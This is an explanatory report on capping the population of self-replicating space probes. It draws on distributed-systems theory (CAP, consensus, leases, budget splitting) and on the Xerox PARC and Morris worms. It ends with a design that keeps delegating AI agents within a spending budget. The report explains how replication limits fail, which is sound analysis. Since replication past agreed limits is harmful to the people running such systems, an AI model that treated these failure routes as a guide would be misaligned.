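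Material would run out eventually, but too late to protect the limit. The Solar System's asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms. If all of it were usable, it could supply 1,000-ton probes through about 51 doublings, which would take 25,500 years at 500 years per doubling (own arithmetic). By then, that one belt would have supplied about two quadrillion probes, and the stop order would still be thousands of years from arriving.

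Stopping early can't compensate for growth this fast. At one doubling every 500 years, one probe becomes about a million in 10,000 years. If the limit is a million and a signal's round trip takes longer than that, the centre would have to send the stop order before the first probe built anything.

Even unrestricted doubling would be manageable if replication were slower. Centauri Dreams reports Matloff's estimate of two occupied systems after 500,000 years and 68.7 billion after 18 million, or one doubling every 500,000 years. That population would grow by about 7 percent during a 50,000-year round trip (own arithmetic).

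Which case applies depends on whether the probes have to travel to find room. Freitas and Merkle describe a change from exponential growth to growth limited by travel. At first, plenty of nearby sites are free, so the population grows as fast as the probes can copy themselves. Later, it can grow only as fast as the volume of the sphere the probes can reach, which increases with the cube of time. Freitas and Merkle illustrate the change for a replication time of 500 years and a top speed of 0.1c.

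We can estimate when this happens by assuming a doubling time of 500 years and Valdes and Freitas's density of suitable stars in the disc, which puts neighbours about 13 light-years apart. If the front advances at the full 0.1c, the two kinds of growth give the same population after about 10,500 years, with some 2 million probes within 1,050 light-years. If 500-year stops slow the front to 0.017c, the populations match after only about 5,000 years, with roughly 1,000 probes within 84 light-years (own arithmetic).

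In the slower case, a round-trip message across those 84 light-years takes 168 years, about a third of a doubling time, so messages are quick compared with growth while the population is still doubling. By the time they become slow, travel already limits the population's growth, so the overshoot stays modest.

A counting scheme would also need a separate rule that allows only one working probe per star. Probes could enforce this rule locally by checking for others before they settle. If the check fails often, the population can return to unrestricted doubling.

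### Why missing reports allow too many copies

The overshoot formula also assumes that every birth report arrives. If a fraction f of the reports goes missing, the true total is N/(1 − f) when the centre's count reaches N, before any overshoot from delay (own arithmetic). If a tenth are missing, the true total is 1.11N. If the centre counts a report twice, the probes stop early. Of these two errors, only missing reports can break the limit, so the errors don't cancel out in their effect on it.

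If probes relay reports through their ancestors, one failed radio can block many reports at once. In the budget example's family of eight probes, A builds B, and B's descendants are D, F and H. Suppose B's radio fails after A has reported B's birth, but B goes on building. If reports from D, F and H all pass through B, A counts five probes instead of eight. Under a limit of eight, A would let the others build three more. B's failed radio would also block the stop order, so B and its descendants might never stop building.

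A break in communications between two regions has a similar effect. Suppose N = 1,000 and the probes have built 800 when the link fails. Each side continues counting from 800 and builds 200 more, so the total reaches 1,200. With a limit on the live population, the excess could be larger. If each side counted the probes it could no longer contact as dead, it could build until it had 1,000 of its own, for a total of 2,000 (own arithmetic).

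The makers could reverse the rule, so that a probe that receives no messages is not allowed to copy itself. Missing messages would then reduce the total instead of increasing it, but the probes would have to agree in some way before making each copy.

### The worms at Xerox

Computer scientists saw a count fail in this way at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers shared a local network. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe programs that ran on several idle machines at once and copied themselves to others when needed. They called each program a worm and its part on each machine a segment.

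Every segment carried the number of machines the worm should occupy. The segments regularly sent their status to one another. If one stopped reporting for some time, the others treated it as dead, removed it from their lists and assigned one segment to find a replacement. Each status update took n(n − 1) messages for n segments, which is only 12 for a worm with four segments but about a trillion for a million probes (own arithmetic). A central count avoids most of this traffic, but it can't produce a stop order if the centre fails.

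Shoch and Hupp explain how a cut cable could make a worm grow. If a worm had one segment at each end of a cable and someone disconnected the middle, each segment would register the other as dead and find a new partner. When the connection returned, there would be two worms with two segments each. A link that worked in only one direction could also cause growth, because one segment would detect no problem while the other searched for a replacement.

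One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. The next morning, they found dozens of machines that had apparently crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon copied itself there, and the machine crashed again. They suspect that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that new segments crashed as soon as they started. The worm remained short of its target number of segments and kept searching for machines.

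The live population of working segments stayed low that night while the cumulative total of machines used kept rising. Probes that counted only working offspring could miss the same kind of rise. If a corrupted design produced copies that failed before they could report, the parents would keep replacing them and use up material each time. Reports sent by the parents before construction would reveal these copies.

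Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency message to stop every running segment. It worked, but it left about 100 dead machines around the building. They later added a separate program, the "worm watcher", which could restrict or shut down a worm that grew beyond set limits. They also made a segment shut itself down if it kept having trouble receiving reports from the others, on the assumption that the fault was its own. After the test period, the worms ran without problems, one of them for more than a month.

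These controls worked because a message could cross the building much faster than a worm could copy itself. A watcher at the galactic centre would not have this advantage over fast-doubling probes. The rule for cut-off segments suits probes better because a probe can stop after a long silence without waiting for an order.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, began breaking into computers on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reports that it spread to thousands of them and that some failed under the load of repeated infections. The program had no limit on its total number of copies, but it had a check that seems to have been meant to limit the copies on each machine, much like a rule of one probe per star.

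In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley reconstructed this check from the program's code. A new copy tried to contact any copy already running on the machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers as a coin toss to decide which had to quit.

Morris deliberately made an exception to his worm's limit on copies. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, he feared that administrators would program their machines to answer falsely that a copy was already present, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got this answer. In Seeley's account of the code, one new copy in seven skipped the check at random, and no later check could remove it. After 70 arrivals, a machine would have about 10 such copies (own arithmetic, assuming nobody removed them), so the limit only slowed the growth in copies.

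The check could also fail when copies did run it. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that if several copies reached a clean machine at about the same time, none of them would find another. Each would then try to become the one that later arrivals contacted. One would succeed, and the rest would keep running without being checked again. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, which also left both copies running. The extra copies slowed the machine further, making timeouts more likely.

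"About the same time" usually meant within 5 to 20 seconds for the Morris worm, but it could mean decades or centuries for probes. Two parents at different stars might each send an offspring to the same free star, and neither would have any record of the other's launch until a message arrived. The offspring would have to resolve the conflict when they met, after both had been counted in the cumulative total.

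Losing copies also stopped late. Seeley explains that a new copy ran the check only after trying to infect at least one other machine, and a copy that lost kept working through its list of passwords before it stopped. At the University of Utah, the main computer science machine became infected at 8:49 p.m. By 10:06, it had reached its maximum of 100 active processes and was unusable. An administrator removed the worms at 10:20, but other worms had overloaded the machine again by 10:41.

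Seeley found another routine, apparently meant to make one copy in 15 send a short message to a computer at Berkeley. Its purpose is unclear, and a programming error kept it from sending anything. A centre that relied on such messages would have counted no copies, however many there were. The same could happen with probes, because every copy would inherit any fault that stopped the original from reporting.

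Instructions for stopping the worm had to travel through the network it was disrupting. In the early hours of 3 November, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that described how to block the attacks. Seeley reports that it took almost two days to get through, because administrators had shut down a mail gateway to fight the worm. Probes that relay a stop order through their ancestors would likewise need alternative routes, because one ancestor that stopped relaying could keep the order from every probe beyond it.

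## Could the probes agree before each copy is built?

A counting scheme can overshoot the limit because probes build first and learn the total later. They could instead agree on every copy before building it. Three problems with this are commonly raised, but none breaks the limit as long as a probe builds nothing while it waits. Agreement is impossible only if every probe must get its answer without waiting for distant ones. It may never finish if messages can take any length of time and a probe can fail. It is always slow across a galaxy, since no message travels faster than light.

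### Two probes and one remaining permission

Suppose the limit N is 1,000 and the probes have built 999. Probes A and B are 50,000 light-years apart, and each has the correct total and enough material for another copy. If B is also about to build, A can't find out for 50,000 years. Until then, A has the same information either way, so a rule that lets A build when B isn't about to build also lets A build when B is. If B follows the same rule, both build and the total reaches 1,001.

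Probe A needs a commitment from probe B never to use the permission. A message that B has built nothing so far would not be enough, because B could have built a copy after sending it.

The makers could avoid the wait by assigning the last permission to A before launch. A could then build at once, and B could not build unless A passed the permission on. But this gives each probe a budget, with s = 2 for A and s = 1 for B. If either probe may use the permission, neither can safely build before hearing from the other.

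*Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in a Danish prescription system. Bob has a prescription for one box of aspirin. He and an accomplice present it at the same time to pharmacies in two towns, each with its own copy of the records. Both copies show one box left, so both pharmacies hand over a box. The copies agreed beforehand, so more accurate records would not have prevented the mistake.

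### When agreement is impossible

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer argued that a service running on many machines can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions at once. A partition is a break in communications that divides the machines into groups. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a precise version of this claim, which became known as the CAP theorem, in 2002.

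*Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of Lynch's work, explains their assumptions. The machines store data that users can read and write. Consistency means all results must fit a single order of operations, as if there were only one copy of the data. Availability means every operation must finish, even if the network loses messages. The proof splits the network in two. If a user changes a value on one side and another user then reads it on the other, the second side must answer without receiving any message about the change, so it returns the old value.

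Gilbert and Lynch's main theorem allows messages to take any length of time to arrive. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), they proved a similar theorem for networks with a maximum delay. Knowing the maximum delay doesn't solve the problem if messages can still be lost, because a probe would know that an overdue message was lost but not what it contained.

The safe choice for a copy limit is to give up availability, as the earlier rule does by barring a probe from building while it receives no messages.

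The theorem also applies when messages are delayed rather than lost. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats a partition as an infinite delay and derives a numerical relationship between delay, inconsistency and unavailability. A probe that must decide today can't use a message due in 50,000 years any more than one that never arrives.

### When agreement may never finish

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) defines consensus as a problem in which each machine proposes a value, no two machines may decide on different values, and every machine that doesn't fail must eventually decide. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic method (one without random choices) can guarantee consensus if even one machine may fail and the system is asynchronous, meaning that there is no upper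 limit on how long a message or a machine may take.

Agreement is difficult because the probes can't tell whether a silent probe is dead or just slow. Suppose three probes, A, B and C, vote on whether A or B gets the last permission to build a copy. A and B each vote for themselves, and nothing arrives from C. If C is dead, A and B could wait forever. If they go ahead without C and choose A, they may contradict a decision that C has already made. C may have voted for B, received B's vote and correctly concluded that B had won by two votes to one.

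Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that every deterministic method that avoids conflicting decisions has at least one pattern of delays that keeps it undecided forever, even if every message eventually arrives. A vote may still finish, and methods that use random choices can reduce the probability of endless indecision to zero. Engineers often use methods such as Paxos, which never produce two different decisions and finish if a majority responds and delays stay moderate for long enough.

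The probes can agree if messages have a known maximum delay and none are lost, because silence then shows that a probe has failed. If at most f probes fail, f + 1 rounds of messages are enough. In each round, every probe sends all the proposals it knows to all the others. If a probe fails while sending, some probes may receive a proposal that others lack. But at least one of the f + 1 rounds passes without a failure, and after it all working probes have the same proposals. They can then apply the same rule, such as choosing the oldest probe's proposal. To tolerate 10 failures across 100,000 light-years, the probes would need 11 rounds, or 1.1 million years, for one decision (own arithmetic, ignoring the time to process messages).

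Light speed sets a minimum delay for a reply but no maximum. A probe 10 light-years away can't answer in less than 20 years, but it might answer after 21 years, or after a million if its transmitter breaks and takes that long to repair. The makers could set a deadline of 1,000 years for every reply, but this works only if a probe that misses the deadline also stops building copies. Otherwise, the others might treat it as dead while its factory is still running.

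### Which decisions need agreement

Many decisions don't need coordination. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a test for this called invariant confluence. Two copies of a database start from the same state and change independently, each obeying a rule such as "no two employees have the same ID". The changes pass the test if merging the copies always gives a result that obeys the rule. Bailis and colleagues prove that machines can then work without coordination, answer every request and end up with the same data, all while keeping to the rule. If the changes fail the test, no method can achieve all of this.

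In the payroll example from Bailis and colleagues, one server gives Stan the ID 5 while another gives it to Mary. Each server's records are valid, but the merged records break the rule that IDs must be unique. If each server assigns IDs only from its own range, the merged records are always valid. In the earlier example of two regions that lost contact, each side counted 1,000 copies, which was within the limit, but the merged total was 1,200. Bailis and colleagues list raising a counter that has an upper limit among the operations that need coordination. With budgets, each probe divides only its own budget, so the sum stays at N when two regions merge their records.

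A second test, known as CALM (consistency as logical monotonicity), is whether new information can ever overturn a conclusion. If it can't, the problem is monotonic. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves that a problem has a consistent solution without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. "The total has reached N", the stable property from the discussion of snapshots, passes this test. But before a probe builds, it needs to know that the total is still below N, and that conclusion fails the test because a report already on its way may overturn it.

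Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extends the test to decisions with several acceptable outcomes, such as elections, and works out what coordination has to achieve when a decision fails it. In his main example, three voters choose between two candidates. An official who has received two votes for the same candidate can announce the winner, because the third vote can't change the result. An official who has one vote for each can safely say that there is no winner yet, but would have to close the polls to make that result final, because a vote might still be on its way. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment. A probe that builds because the total seems to be below N is in the same position as an official declaring a final result of no winner, since it relies on no other probe having used the last permission.

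Hellerstein also describes a counter that can't go above 9, followed by a check for whether the count has reached 10. The check can always correctly answer "no", whereas with an ordinary counter a "no" could never be final because the count might still rise. Neither the capped counter nor the check needs a commitment. A budget's splitting rule similarly makes a total above N impossible, so no probe has to check for one.

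The table applies these tests to several decisions that probes might face.

| Decision | Must the probes agree first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report that the total has reached N | No | Later reports can't reverse it |
| Build because the total is below N | Yes | Another probe may be using the last permission |
| Name an offspring from the parent's own range of names | No | No other parent uses that range |
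| Settle a star that any probe may claim | Yes | Two probes may claim it at once |
| Shut down if at least one other probe is still working | Yes | The last two may shut down at once |
| Build from one's own share | No | No other probe may use that share |

### Voting when the membership keeps growing

Probes could use a majority vote to decide which probe gets each permission to build a copy. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if each member votes only once on each permission, two probes can't both win it. With five voters, three can decide even if the other two have failed, whereas a vote that needs every member would stall after one failure. If a partition splits the group in two, the side with the majority can continue while the other waits.

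This protection disappears if the probes disagree about which probes are members. Suppose there are nine probes, A to I, but A, B and C haven't yet heard of the four newest, F to I. A, B and C approve a copy with three votes out of the five probes they know of. D, E, F, G and H know of all nine and approve a different copy with five votes out of nine. Each group has a majority of its own list and no probe has voted twice, but both groups have used the same permission.

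Hellerstein reports that Baccaert and Ketsman define a task as needing coordination when machines can't do it without a list of all participants. Hellerstein doesn't assume such a list by default, but a system's designer can add one as shared knowledge from the start. Probes can't start with a complete list because most of them don't exist yet.

The probes could update the list by voting. Each approved copy would join the list, and the next vote would need a majority of the new list, so the votes would have to take place one after another. Bailis and colleagues point out that if conflicting decisions take d seconds each and machines handle them one at a time, they can make at most 1/d decisions per second. Light takes about 75 milliseconds to travel between the most distant places on Earth, which allows about 13 decisions per second. With a round trip of 50,000 years, approving a million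 copies one by one would take 50 billion years, several times the age of the galaxy (own arithmetic). Approving copies in large groups would take less time, but the probes would have to collect the requests first.

Probe failures would eventually stop the voting. Suppose the limit is 2,000 and the probes have built 1,000, of which 500 no longer work. A majority of the 1,000 listed voters is 501, so the 500 working probes can't approve any of the 1,000 copies still allowed. Removing the dead probes from the list would have required a vote while at least 501 probes still worked, and a silent probe might not have been dead.

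Even a successful vote can take longer than asking a single centre. Suppose the probes fill a flat disc evenly to a radius of 25,000 light-years. A probe at the edge must contact probes up to about 29,000 light-years away to include half of the others, so its vote takes about 58,000 years, while asking the centre and getting a reply takes 50,000 (own arithmetic, assuming every probe responds immediately).

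### The cost of asking a centre

The makers could instead put a fixed committee at the origin, such as five machines around one star. Its membership would be known from the start, and it could vote within hours. Every probe would ask the committee before building a copy, and the committee would subtract one from the remaining permissions each time it approved a request. The total can't exceed N because the committee counts approvals, not reports of finished copies. If the whole committee failed, building would stop because no probe could get approval.

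The cost is the waiting time, which grows with distance. Consider a line of probes that moves away from the centre in hops of 10 light-years at 0.1c, with 500 years of building at each star. To cover 25,000 light-years, it needs 2,500 hops, which take 250,000 years of flight and 1.25 million years of building, or 1.5 million years altogether. If each probe also asks the centre and waits for the answer before it starts building, it waits 20 years at the first star, 40 at the second and 50,000 at the last. The waits add up to

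20 × (1 + 2 + … + 2,500) ≈ 62.5 million years.

The expansion therefore takes about 64 million years, roughly 43 times as long. The table shows the same calculation for shorter distances (own arithmetic, assuming no failures and immediate approval).

| Distance covered | Flight and building | Waiting for permission | Total time compared with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 6,000 years | 1,100 years | 1.2 times |
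| 1,000 light-years | 60,000 years | 101,000 years | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 light-years | 600,000 years | 10 million years | 18 times |
| 25,000 light-years | 1.5 million years | 62.5 million years | 43 times |

Flight and building time grows in proportion to distance, while waiting time grows with the square of distance. Central permission is therefore practical for a region a few hundred light-years across, and the waits exceed all other delays only when the line extends beyond about 600 light-years. For a front this slow, a simple count would overshoot the limit by about 7 percent in a disc. Using central permission to avoid that excess would add more than 60 million years of delay at 25,000 light-years.

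If each probe requested permission when it left its parent's star and prepared its factory while waiting, this would save at most 600 years per hop, or 1.5 million years in total. To avoid the long waits, a probe would have to request permissions for its descendants long before they existed, and granting those in advance would be the same as giving the probe a budget share.

### Why one owner can spend without asking

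Digital payment systems face a similar problem because they must stop people from spending the same money twice. Bitcoin does this by having its participants reach consensus on a single order for all payments. Guerraoui and colleagues show that consensus is unnecessary if each account has only one owner.

In their system, the owner calculates the balance by adding up the incoming payments in the record and subtracting the outgoing ones. The record may be out of date, but it can only be missing incoming payments, because only the owner can withdraw money and so knows about every withdrawal. An old record can therefore lead the owner to refuse a payment that the account could cover, but never to approve one that it couldn't. A probe with its own share of the copy limit has the same advantage, since no other probe can reduce its budget.

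Guerraoui and colleagues measure the difficulty by an account's consensus number, the largest number of machines that could reach consensus using such accounts and ordinary shared memory. An account with k owners has a consensus number of k, so an account with a single owner doesn't help even two machines agree. Their proof uses a shared account to hold an election. For two owners, the account starts with 4 units. The first owner tries to withdraw 3, and the second tries to withdraw 2. Only one can succeed, because the two withdrawals total 5 units. If 1 unit remains, the first owner has won, and if 2 remain, the second has. Running a shared account safely must therefore be at least as hard as reaching consensus between its owners.

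If two probes shared a budget, they would face this problem every time either wanted to use it. Only the two owners would have to agree, not the rest of the galaxy, and they may not need to agree every time. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) describes a system that lets the owners of a shared account make payments in parallel as long as the payments together don't exceed the balance, and uses consensus only when they might. Probes would have to exchange messages even to check whether their copies would exceed the budget, so splitting it is simpler.

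Guerraoui and colleagues also consider dishonest owners, who might send different payments to different people. They use a secure broadcast, which ensures that all honest participants receive the same payments from each owner in the same order. This is easier than consensus because payments from different owners don't need a common order. In a preliminary test with up to 100 machines, the system handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus.

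*Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) adds a way for one owner to make many payments from the same account at the same time. A fixed group of 3f + 1 machines, called validators, checks the payments. Up to f of them may be Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including sending false messages. Messages may take any length of time, but payments go through only if messages between honest validators eventually arrive.

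Each payment needs signatures from 2f + 1 validators, and each validator may sign for only a fraction (f + 1)/(2f + 1) of the balance. With f = 1, there are four validators, one of them dishonest, and each payment needs three signatures. If the balance is 9 units, each validator may sign for 6, so the three honest validators can sign for 18 together. Each unit spent uses at least two honest signatures, so no more than 9 units can be spent, even if the dishonest validator signs everything.

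The dishonest validator could also refuse to sign. All three honest ones would then have to sign every payment, and they would reach their limits after 6 units. The owner would send them a list of the completed payments, and they would set new limits based on the remaining 3 units. Earlier designs divided the balance among the machines, which is enough if machines can only crash. If they can also act dishonestly (Byzantine faults), a single machine could approve any number of payments from its share.

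Sridhar and colleagues tested Stingray on groups of 10 and 50 validators in different parts of the world. They compared it with the fast payment method of Sui, an existing blockchain that handles payments from the same account one at a time. Sui processed about two such payments per second. Stingray processed 10,000 to 20,000 with 50 validators and about 100,000 with 10, usually in less than half a second each. When payments came from different accounts, the two systems performed about equally. With three of 10 validators crashed, throughput for these payments fell to about 70,000 per second, and the delay rose to about one second. They did not test Byzantine faults, for which they rely on a mathematical proof.

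Stingray processes these payments without consensus, but each one still needs signatures from more than two-thirds of the validators. Collecting them would take tens of thousands of years if the validators were spread across the galaxy. Stingray's safety proof also requires a known number of validators. With four validators, at most one of them dishonest, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest validator belongs to both. If validators were added without everyone knowing, two groups of three might no longer overlap.

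A probe that draws on its own share of the copy limit needs neither validators nor a membership list, because it relies on its own memory of what it has given away. But if that memory is wrong, or a second copy of the share exists, no other machine will catch the problem before the probe uses the share.

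## What happens when a budget share is lost?

When a probe is destroyed, its unused budget is lost, so the total stays below N. In the earlier family of eight, A builds B and gives it 4 of the 8 units. If B breaks up in flight, B's 3 remaining units are never used and A still has only its own 4, so the total ends at 5, including B. The earlier proof covers this case because broken probes stay on its list.

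### How much halving loses

Suppose each offspring fails with probability q before it builds anything, independently of the others, and that parents never fail. Let E(s) be the expected number of working probes that a budget of s produces, its holder included. After one replication, the parent holds s/2 for certain and the offspring holds s/2 with probability 1 − q, so

E(s) = E(s/2) + (1 − q)E(s/2) = (2 − q)E(s/2).

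If N = 2^37 (about 137 billion), the budget reaches 1 after 37 halvings, so the expected number of working probes is (2 − q)^37, which is a fraction (1 − q/2)^37 of N. The cumulative total is slightly higher because it includes the offspring that failed (own arithmetic).

| Chance that an offspring fails (q) | Working probes ÷ N | All probes built ÷ N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 83% | 84% |
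| 5% | 39% | 41% |
| 10% | 15% | 17% |

A failure rate of 10 percent reduces the number of probes by 85 percent because each unit of budget has to survive many launches. On average, a unit passes to an offspring in half of the 37 rounds, which means 18 or 19 launches. Early failures do the most damage. If the first offspring fails, about 69 billion units are lost, whereas the failure of an offspring with a share of 1 removes only that offspring.

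The makers can't make up for lost shares by issuing a budget larger than N at the start, because N would no longer be a hard limit. With q = 1%, a starting budget of 1.19N would bring the average total to about N, but the total could rise to as much as 1.19N if few probes failed.

### Smaller shares and larger reserves

A parent can reduce the loss by sending less of its budget with each launch. Suppose it divides its budget into equal parts, keeps one, and gives the others to offspring that it builds one after another, and its offspring do the same. The table shows the results for N = 1,024, calculated for this report with the same assumptions as before and one copy per round.

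| Equal parts | Largest share on one launch | Rounds needed | Working probes ÷ N, q = 1% | Working probes ÷ N, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (halving) | 512 | 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | 256 | 15 | 96% | 68% |
| 32 | 32 | 62 | 98% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 | 99% | 90% |

The long line described earlier, in which each probe passes on all but 1 of its budget, does far worse than any of these. A single failure ends the line, so a budget of 1,024 produces on average only about 100 working probes when q = 1% and about 10 when q = 10%.

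Small shares leave a large reserve with the parent, and the parent may also break down. If every working probe has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in each round, a first probe that gives away one unit at a time needs 1,023 rounds and has a 64 percent chance of failing before it finishes. On average, it builds only about 640 copies. Halving takes only 10 rounds, so about 1 percent of the total is lost at the same failure rate. Dividing into 32 parts loses about 3 percent (own arithmetic). If both launches and parents can fail, a moderate number of parts is therefore safer than either extreme.

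### Why silence doesn't prove a loss

The makers might want to recover lost budget through reissue, which means granting a share again when they believe it is lost. Reissue can break the limit because, as in the voting example, a silent probe may still be working.

Suppose a probe issues 100 shares of one million units each, hears nothing from the holders for a long time, assumes they are all dead, and reissues the shares. If 20 of the holders are still alive, they can use their 20 million units and their replacements can use another 20 million, so the total can exceed N by 20 million. The 80 dead holders add another 80 to the excess, since each used one unit of its share by existing (own arithmetic, assuming that they had built nothing). If a dead holder had built offspring, those might also be alive and hold parts of the old share.

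Being fairly sure that each silent holder is dead isn't enough. If 100 holders are silent and each is 99 percent likely to be dead, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are dead is only about 37 percent (own arithmetic).

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* traces the impossibility of guaranteed consensus to the same difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a very slow one. It studies failure detectors, which keep a list of machines they suspect have crashed. A detector is complete if it eventually suspects every machine that crashes, and accurate to the extent that it avoids suspecting machines that still work.

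Most detectors list a machine as suspected dead if no message arrives from it within a time limit, much as the Xerox worm's segments treated a segment as dead when its reports stopped. If a message arrives later, the detector takes the machine off the list and allows it more time in future. If message delays have no upper limit, the detector can go on making mistakes forever.

Even a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes can be good enough for consensus. The weakest kind that Chandra and Toueg consider must meet two conditions. For each crashed machine, some working machine must eventually suspect it permanently, and there must be at least one working machine that, after some time, no other working machine suspects. Consensus is then possible if a majority of the machines keep working. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, the machines may never decide, but they won't make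 conflicting decisions.

A wrong suspicion alone does no lasting harm because the detector can withdraw it. But if the share has been reissued, the new holder may have built a million probes by the time the old holder's message arrives. The detector also learns how long to wait partly from its own mistakes, and each mistake could let two holders use the same share.

Chandra and Toueg mention another approach, used in a system called Isis. If Isis wrongly suspects that a machine has crashed, it forces the machine to crash, which makes the suspicion true. An issuer could likewise order a silent probe to stop replicating, but it couldn't safely reissue the share until the probe confirmed the order. A probe that is out of contact can't receive the order or confirm it.

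### Shares that expire

The holder could instead agree in advance to stop at a fixed time. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation has a lease on a file, the server lets nobody change it without that workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its own copy without checking. If the workstation crashes or loses contact, the server waits until the lease expires before allowing the change.

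In tests and calculations, keeping unshared files consistent with 10-second leases took about a tenth of the traffic that would be needed if workstations checked the server every time. Ten seconds was plenty because messages took only milliseconds. If a probe is 1,000 light-years from the issuer, a renewal request and its reply take 2,000 years, so the probe's lease would have to last several thousand years.

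A lease also loses some of its term in transit. Gray and Cheriton subtract the message's travel time and an allowance for clock differences. A 5,000-year lease sent by radio to a probe 1,000 light-years away has at most 4,000 years left when it arrives.

If the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the issuer may reissue the share while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early or the issuer wait longer than necessary. Gray and Cheriton therefore require a known limit on how far the clocks can drift apart.

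Time dilation causes the dangerous kind of error, because a moving probe's clock runs slow compared with the issuer's. While 100,000 years pass on a probe moving at 0.1c, about 100,500 pass for an issuer at rest. If both count 100,000 years from launch on their own clocks, the issuer will reissue the share about 500 years too early. At 0.5c, the gap would be about 15,500 years. The gap is smaller for probes that stop often. A line of probes that flies for 100 years at 0.1c and then builds for 500 at each star falls only about 80 years behind (own arithmetic, ignoring the motion of the stars and the effects of gravity).

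The makers can allow for these errors if they know the probes' top speed and the quality of the clocks. Suppose the lease lasts T years on the holder's clock, and either clock may be wrong by up to a fraction d. The issuer must then wait until its own clock shows

γT(1 + d)/(1 − d),

where γ is the time dilation factor at top speed. For T = 100,000 years, a top speed of 0.1c and clocks accurate to 1 percent, the wait is about 102,500 years (own arithmetic). The lease must also cover the holder's descendants. Each offspring should get only the time left on its parent's lease, since a family that started a new term with every copy might never have to stop.

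Even with perfect clocks, the issuer can't safely reissue the whole share. When a lease on a file expires, the server gets the whole right back, but a probe that builds a copy uses up a unit of budget for good. If a holder with a million units builds 600,000 probes and then goes silent, only 400,000 units are left when its lease expires, and the issuer doesn't know this number without a report.

A minimum building time would give the issuer an upper limit on how much of a share the holder has used. If every copy takes at least 500 years, one probe's family can double at most 10 times in 5,000 years. A holder with a 5,000-year lease on a million units would have at most 1,024 probes when the lease expires, and the issuer could safely reissue the other 998,976 units (own arithmetic, assuming that nobody finishes a copy after expiry). But a permanent share of 1,024 would have let the holder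 build just as many probes before it needed more, without any clocks.

All of this assumes that the holder obeys. Gray and Cheriton's leases guarantee consistency only if certain Byzantine failures, including clock failures, don't occur. A probe that ignores the expiry date keeps its old budget while the new holder uses the reissued one, as in the example of the 20 silent holders. The issuer can't prevent this from a distance, and it might not find out for thousands of years.

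### How ad hoc networks recover lost addresses

Computer networks have had to recover lost shares of a divided supply. In a mobile ad hoc network, wireless devices communicate directly with one another, and each needs a unique address. Mohsin and Prakash (2002), in *IP address assignment in a mobile ad hoc network*, point out that such a network can't rely on a central server to assign them. In their scheme, each device has a block of addresses and gives half of it to a newcomer, so no two blocks overlap. A probe can use the same halving rule for its budget.

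A device that leaves in an orderly way can return its addresses, but one that crashes or moves out of range takes them with it. Nesargi and Prakash's *MANETconf* also distinguishes these cases, and after an abrupt departure the remaining devices must notice the loss and reclaim the address. Where devices hold blocks of addresses, they periodically compare records to find blocks whose holders have disappeared, and make those addresses available again.

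When a device goes missing from a small network, another device can take over its block of addresses. If the missing device comes back, two devices may have the same address, but one of them can change to a new one. Reassigning a lost probe's share of the copy budget is riskier. Comparing records across a galaxy would take up to 100,000 years, and if two probes have used the same share, the extra copies already exist and remain part of the cumulative total.

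### A budget system for AI agents

AI agents that spend money on a user's behalf resemble the probes more closely, because a payment, like a finished probe, may be impossible to undo. These agents are programs that carry out tasks and can pass part of their work and budget to other agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how such a system can stay within its budget when agents fail or lose contact.

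A system starts with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The program in charge waits, declares A dead and returns A's share to the common budget. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through. The system has made three payments with a budget for two, although every step seemed reasonable at the time.

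To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep every unit in exactly one of six categories, so that at all times

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent's ledger reserves the most an action could cost before the agent acts. The ledger moves that amount into quarantine and then releases the request. A crash between quarantine and release can tie up budget for a payment that never happened. Zhu and Wang accept this because the reverse order could allow a payment with no budget behind it. For the same reason, a parent probe lowers its own budget before handing over a share.

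Every request goes through a gateway, a trusted program that carries out each accepted request only once and records the result. If the gateway confirms a payment, the ledger commits the actual cost and makes the rest available again. If the gateway proves that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later, the whole amount becomes available. If the gateway gives no answer, the amount stays in quarantine unless an administrator permanently forfeits it.

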